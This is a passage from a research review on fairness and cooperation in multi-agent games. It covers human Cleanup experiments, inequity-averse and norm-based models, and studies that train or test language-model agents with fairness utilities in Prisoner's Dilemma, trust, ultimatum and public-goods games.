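A later write-up of the same experiment, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, concludes that anonymity destroys cooperation in Cleanup. The figures don't support such a strong claim, because anonymous groups did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points. The researchers counted players as cooperators if they cleaned on at least 76 steps of an episode. In groups with no cooperators, players ate about 110 apples each, or 550 for the group, far below the anonymous groups' average of 982 points.

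Some of this cleaning may have been selfish, because a lone cooperator ate 150 apples on average, 40 more than a player in a group with no cooperators. A lone defector among four cooperators ate 466, compared with 372 for players in fully cooperative groups. People in Cleanup therefore had a reason to defect when everyone else cooperated (greed) but not when everyone else defected (fear), as in Chicken. The comparison is rough because players chose their own roles, and those who cleaned alone may have been better at the game.

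The experiment also changed two things at once, because identifiable players could both recognise one another and see a scoreboard of who had cleaned. 94% said they had paid attention to the scoreboard's five bars, but only 33% said they had paid attention to the single bar shown when players were anonymous. Participants also reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 against 1.8 on a seven-point scale). This supports the reputation account, but people may also have learned from the scoreboard that cleaning was expected, or that they were doing less than the others. Separating these effects would require a condition with distinct colours and no bars.

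The later write-up argues that anonymity should not affect the 2018 inequity-averse agents or agents with a social value orientation (SVO), because both respond to how rewards are distributed and not to who receives them. If so, neither model would reproduce the experiment's main result. This is an inference from the formulas, since the researchers tested only reputation agents in the two conditions.

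### Which agents people want to play with

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play Coins with agents. In this game, each player can take the other's coins. One agent was selfish (an SVO of 0 degrees) and another was prosocial (45 degrees). Each also had a clumsy version that replaced half of its actions with random ones. Across three studies, 501 participants played one-minute episodes and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent seemed. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for warmth and one for competence.

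In the first study, 101 people rated the prosocial agents 2.52 for warmth on a five-point scale and the selfish agents 0.75. They thought the selfish agents slightly more competent, at 2.42 against 2.10, but still preferred the prosocial ones. They preferred the clumsier of the two selfish agents, perhaps because it was worse at taking their coins. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23, while each extra point of competence multiplied them by 0.78. The pattern was the same in a second study of 99 people, where the researchers raised all payoffs by 2 so that nobody could lose money.

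Stating a preference commits people to nothing, so the third study gave them a choice with consequences. Each of 301 participants played one episode with one agent, then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Each extra point of rated warmth multiplied the odds of staying with the agent by 2.10 (95% interval 1.69 to 2.65), while rated competence made no detectable difference. Together, the two ratings predicted the choice better than either the participant's score or which agent they had played with.

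People evidently notice when an agent takes their interests into account, and they seek out such agents. This may help explain how concern for others survives among people. By choosing warm partners, people do some of the grouping that the program had to do in Wang and colleagues' evolutionary experiments. However, participants rated warmth after playing, so the ratings may largely summarise how the agent had just treated them and are not an independent cause of the choice.

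The study also provides little evidence about inequity aversion, because its prosocial agents were not inequity-averse. Their reward came from the weighted sum that Madhushani and colleagues later used, which does not account for how the coins are split.

The participants' comments bear more directly on inequity aversion. People who met prosocial agents often mentioned guilt. One wrote that an agent's niceness "made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another felt bad too, but admitted to stealing coins because it was easy, so guilt apparently did not restrain that player. Selfish agents made people angry, and one participant wanted to delete the program. The angry players complained of hostility and taunting, which suggests that they were also judging intentions, a factor the Fehr–Schmidt formula leaves out.

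### Norms instead of preferences

People may clean the river because they have learned that everyone should do a share of the chores, whatever anyone earns. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) develop a general theory of this kind in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Joel Leibo was also joint first author of the 2018 paper. DeepMind's researchers were already moving in this direction in 2022, when *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues) described using agents as models of human behaviour to study how norms and institutions arise.

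In the 2024 theory, a shared sense of what is appropriate guides people's behaviour. This sense differs between settings, is often arbitrary, works largely automatically and changes over time. Among strangers it consists of norms. A behaviour is a norm if people across a large group conventionally approve of it or disapprove of its opposite, and a convention is a pattern that people repeat because of precedent. Leibo and colleagues propose that the brain makes individual decisions by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. Given the situation and what has happened so far, it produces a likely next step. On this account, a player who sees a dirty river does what people usually do there, without having to compare how many apples each player has.

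Leibo and colleagues think that people continue to want different things but can live together because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including norms. They reject the idea that a society works because its members share some deep objective. A designer who follows this view would spend less effort on finding the right reward for each agent and more on how a group forms and enforces its expectations.

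The human data from Cleanup fit this account. Groups of people earned about as much in the first episode of each condition as in the last, so they did not learn to cooperate during the experiment. Each participant played 28,000 steps, while each reputation agent trained for 100 million. Most of the participants' willingness to clean must have come from before the experiment. The tutorials had also told them that dirt stops apples from growing, so they did not need guilt as an early warning, and the experiment cannot test that part of the 2018 argument.

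The same people also cleaned more when others could see what they did, even though apples were worth the same. Fixed weights on payoffs do not predict this. Estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary with the task, and people can pick up a teacher's fairness preferences, which also suggests that the weights are not fixed. Hughes and colleagues noted in 2018 that aversion to being ahead varies between cultures.

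A dislike of unequal payoffs also doesn't settle how a group should divide its work, because five players who rotate and five who each clean their own stretch of river could all earn the same. A norm theorist would say that precedent decides between the two arrangements. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* offers another explanation, that taking turns is easier to learn. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce, which reliably signals to the players in the orchard that someone else should go. Separate territories rarely arise by chance, so learners seldom discover that they work.

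The weakness of the norm theory is that if norms can be arbitrary, differ between settings and change over time, some norm will fit almost any result once it is known. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure the norm before the game, for example by asking people how much cleaning each player ought to do. Leibo and colleagues say that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness. By that standard, their theory would have to predict how much less an anonymous group will clean, but knowing the norm is not enough to calculate the amount.

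### A reply on behalf of preferences

People who know a norm still need a reason to follow it. An agent could know that everyone is supposed to clean and still stay in the orchard. The reputation agents show how a preference can supply the reason. They compare how much they clean because the norm is about cleaning, and their weights determine how much they mind falling short. The preference also depends on the norm, because these agents work only if everyone already knows that cleaning is what counts. The later write-up lists this as a limitation.

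This is a good defence of preference models in general, but it means giving up the claim that people cooperate because they dislike unequal payoffs. A reputation agent would incur no penalty for a very unequal split of the apples as long as everyone had cleaned equally.

Anonymity would probably not affect the 2018 agents, because the program gives them every player's earnings. People in the experiment were not shown anyone else's earnings in either condition. They had to judge who was ahead by watching who was eating, which is much harder when four players look the same. A person who dislikes unequal payoffs might therefore behave differently under anonymity, so the experiment does not rule out inequity aversion in people.

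A further experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying whether players can recognise one another and whether the bars show cleaning, earnings or nothing. Inequity-averse people should respond to bars that show earnings, even if they cannot tell whose bar is whose. People who care about their reputation should respond mainly to bars that show cleaning, and only when others can link the bars to players. People who follow a norm they learned elsewhere should clean about the same amount in every condition, unless the bars change how they think they are supposed to play.

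## Fairness preferences in training language-model agents

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest began by acting at random, so a habit of cleaning or leaving apples unpicked could only come from their rewards. A large language model has already learned to predict a great deal of human writing, much of it about who deserves what, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful and harmless. A social reward therefore adjusts habits the model already has about how to divide money and treat partners.

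No published study appears to have trained a language model on the Fehr–Schmidt utility, though researchers have used it to describe models' behavior. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) fitted it to models' choices in allocation games and found more aversion to inequality than people usually show. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a similar term for the gap in payoffs. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes using such utilities first to describe a model's play and then to generate training examples. The study closest to the 2018 work follows this plan but trains on two other utilities.

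### Training on worked examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on three two-player games, each with six sets of payoffs, in 50 sessions. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The second was a trust game in which one player can invest money and the other can return part of the proceeds or keep everything. The third was an ultimatum game with a choice between an equal and an unequal offer.

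The researchers summarised the choices with this utility:

$$U_i = (1-k)\,E[x_i] + k\,E^*[x_i] - \alpha\,E[\max(x_j - x_i, 0)] - \beta\,E[\max(x_i - x_j, 0)]$$

Here $E$ is an average based on what the player expects the partner to do, and $E^*$ is the average if the partner followed the player's own strategy. $k$ is the Kantian weight from Alger and Weibull's theory. Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o, one on a selfish utility with all three weights at zero and one on a moral utility with $k = 0.5$ and no envy or guilt. The table compares them with the original model and with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

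| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Answers cooperation with cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Estimated $\alpha$ (envy) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Estimated $\beta$ (guilt) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
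| Estimated $k$ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Before training, GPT-4o's estimated guilt weight, $\beta$, was far higher than people's, and its envy weight was close to zero. But a fixed rule to cooperate would produce much the same estimates. Leaving the Kantian term aside, any $\beta$ above 0.56 makes cooperation the better response to cooperation in all six versions of the dilemma. GPT-4o responded this way at least 90% of the time in each version, while people did so 15% to 50% of the time, depending on the payoffs. Lu and colleagues also suspect a fixed rule, and treat the weights as a summary of behaviour rather than evidence of how the model works internally.

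Each version learned from 400 worked examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each example gives the payoffs, the reasoning and the best strategy, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. The utility therefore determines which answer is correct, but the model never receives it as a reward.

In one example, $T = 90$, $R = 81$, $P = 38$ and $S = 34$. The selfish agent expects 28% of partners to answer cooperation with cooperation, and 11% to cooperate even after a defection. Cooperating first is then worth 47.2 points and defecting first 43.7, so it cooperates. As second player, it answers cooperation with defection, because 90 is more than 81. A Kantian agent also takes into account what it would earn if its partner used the same strategy. If both answered cooperation with defection, each would earn 34 in one role and 90 in the other, or 62 on average. If both answered with cooperation, each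 would earn 81. With $k = 0.5$, this difference is enough to make it cooperate.

The moral version learned more than a general tendency to cooperate. It answered cooperation with cooperation every time in five of the six test dilemmas, but only 32% of the time in the sixth, which had payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10. In that game, two players who take turns exploiting each other do better than two who always cooperate. The game therefore fails the third condition for a social dilemma, and a Kantian agent has no reason to reciprocate cooperation in it.

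The model's earlier preferences also partly survived training. Lu and colleagues chose 80% of the examples so that inequity aversion and altruism would lead to different answers from the intended utility, yet the estimated guilt weight fell only to 0.22 in the selfish version and 0.44 in the moral one. Some of the remaining weight may be an artefact, since guilt and Kantian reasoning often lead to the same move. But the selfish version still returned money in more than half of the trust games, which a selfish player would never do.

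Both versions did worse in the ultimatum game. Refusing an offer leaves each player with 10 points, and even the lowest offer is worth 15, so both versions should have accepted every offer. They accepted about half of the unequal offers, well below the original model's 92%, and the selfish version refused the lowest offer every time. The selfish version also opened the Prisoner's Dilemma with cooperation in every test, although defection was the better choice given its stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperation was the best opening move in too many of its training examples.

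They then tested the two versions outside these games. Both approved of self-driving cars that sacrifice passengers to save more lives, but the selfish version was less willing to buy one if its family would be aboard. In a pricing game between two firms, the moral version charged the lowest prices, whether the prompt encouraged high prices or stressed competition. The training clearly affected behavior outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in the games where the intended utility gives a definite answer, the agents often didn't choose it.

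Prompting is an easier way to change a model's behaviour, but the evidence on it is mixed. When Lu and colleagues described GPT-4o as selfish or moral in a prompt, it still cooperated often and responded little to payoffs. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports more success with prompts that specify a social value orientation (SVO). In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), players with selfish SVO prompts refused more trades, as intended, but 81% of the groups survived a game that human groups lose more often. The paper suggests that the models may have a prosocial tendency that the prompts cannot fully override, or that the set-up made them communicate more reliably than people do.

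### Training on rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, came closer to the 2018 method by using reinforcement learning with intrinsic rewards. They trained Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt used neutral labels for the two moves and showed the model only the previous round. The model played against either another learner or tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move.

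| Reward | Formula | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | $r_i$ | Defects |
| Norm | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never breaks the norm, and mostly cooperates |
| Total points | $r_i + r_j$ | Cooperates |
| Own points and norm | $r_i$, minus 3 for breaking the norm | Cooperates and defects about equally, but avoids breaking the norm |

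The Fehr–Schmidt utility would fit into this procedure without other changes. Defecting against a cooperator would yield $4 - 4\beta$ instead of 4, so a guilt weight above 0.25 would make cooperation the better reply. The norm is easier to apply outside a laboratory, because the agent needs to know only its partner's last move. Tennant and colleagues point out that a reward based on total points requires knowing what the partner earned, as inequity aversion does.

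The selfish model's behaviour is odd, because constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 1 point per round after the first, while constant cooperation earns 3. A selfish agent that looked ahead would cooperate. This one seems to have learned only from immediate rewards, so the experiment does not show whether a fairness reward helps language models when the harm is delayed, as in Cleanup and Harvest.

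Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four other two-player games, with new labels for the moves. The model trained on the norm still almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated. The model trained on total points cooperated whatever its partner had done, even in a game where the group sometimes earns more if a player defects. It had evidently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. The models' behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels. The models often kept to their trained pattern of labels even in unrelated questions with no payoffs.

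*MoralReason* (2025) reasonably objects that these test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the values generalise. It also criticises Tennant and colleagues and Lu and colleagues for training only on final answers, not reasoning, but this second criticism does not fit the worked examples that Lu and colleagues used.

A reward for total points also leaves an agent open to exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem in three two-player dilemmas, using Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its most successful agents used Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's moves affect what its partner learns. Without any preference for equal payoffs, they cooperated with one another and with agents trained on total rewards, but avoided exploitation by agents trained on their own rewards.

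### What fairness training would have to correct

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested models that nobody had trained for fairness in these games. Seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, an agent could spend one token to give another member one token or take away three. If everyone contributed everything, each would earn 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

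Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or less | Tokens earned per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 0.00 |
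| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 0.60 |

The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini's groups moved towards giving nothing. However, o3-mini did not free-ride at medium reasoning effort and kept giving about half. In a single run at high effort, its agents earned less than if nobody had contributed, apparently because they spent so much on punishing one another. The models differ in much more than reasoning, but Lu and colleagues found the same tendency in their own games, where o3-mini and its successor o4-mini hardly ever cooperated.

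The models' explanations suggest that the older models may cooperate partly because they miscalculate their own payoff. Llama justified a full contribution by arguing that it would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong unless rewards from other members make up the difference, because a token in a pot shared by seven returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. By contrast, o1-mini correctly worked out that, in a group without sanctions, it would earn most by giving nothing. If miscalculation does explain some of the older models' cooperation, better reasoning will remove that cooperation. A fairness reward would give an agent a reason to contribute even when it calculates its payoff correctly.

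The reward would have to be strong, because under Fehr and Schmidt's condition, a player in a pot shared by seven gives nothing without sanctions unless $\beta$ is at least 0.77. Even then, one selfish member is enough to stop all contributions. GPT-4o's estimated $\beta$ of 0.61 is below this threshold, but GPT-4o contributed more than two thirds of its tokens and almost never punished anyone. A designer therefore could not measure a model's guilt ($\beta$) in the Prisoner's Dilemma and train in just the missing amount.

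### Fair words and costly acts

It is easy to get a language model to express a preference for fairness. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), a single instruction to care only about fairness between players made models choose the smaller payoff gap in nearly every game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models often favour fair splits when they divide a sum of money, but that the standing instructions in the prompt change their behaviour considerably. These results show that a model can apply a fairness rule, but not that it will keep to the rule when another choice has a higher payoff.

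*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested this by adding a moral context to repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public-goods games. Models often failed to do what the context called for, especially when it would lose them points. But they do sometimes give up money for fairness. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a model judged how one player had split \$30 with another, and could give up part of its own \$10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. GPT-4o was one of several models that did this often. Yet in the public-goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where free-riding would have hurt GPT-4o itself, it used its tokens almost entirely for rewards rather than punishment. A model's willingness to punish in one setting therefore seems to be a poor predictor of its willingness in another, though GPT-4o's groups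 had no extreme free-riders to punish.

How altruistic a model sounds and how generously it acts seem to share some causes inside the model. Researchers can find a direction in a network's internal activity that is associated with altruistic answers, and push the activity along it while the model plays a game. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), this made a model's answers sound more altruistic and raised its average gift in the dictator game from \$15 to as much as \$55. Pushing the opposite way did not reliably make the model selfish, and a strong push even increased its offers. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) had more success in both directions. Pushing along a direction found in the dictator game raised investment in the trust game from 16% to 43% of the money, and pushing the opposite way lowered it to 3%. Generosity in different games therefore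 has something in common inside the network, which gives some reason to hope that training in one game will carry over to others.

However, "costly" means little when the money exists only in the prompt. Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from \$0.50 to \$5,000, and GPT-4o's choices did not change. In reinforcement learning, points can affect the agent by changing its parameters. Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model first for its own points and then with a moral reward, and it unlearned some of its selfishness. They did not try the opposite order, which would show how long a trained preference for fairness lasts once the model is rewarded for selfishness.
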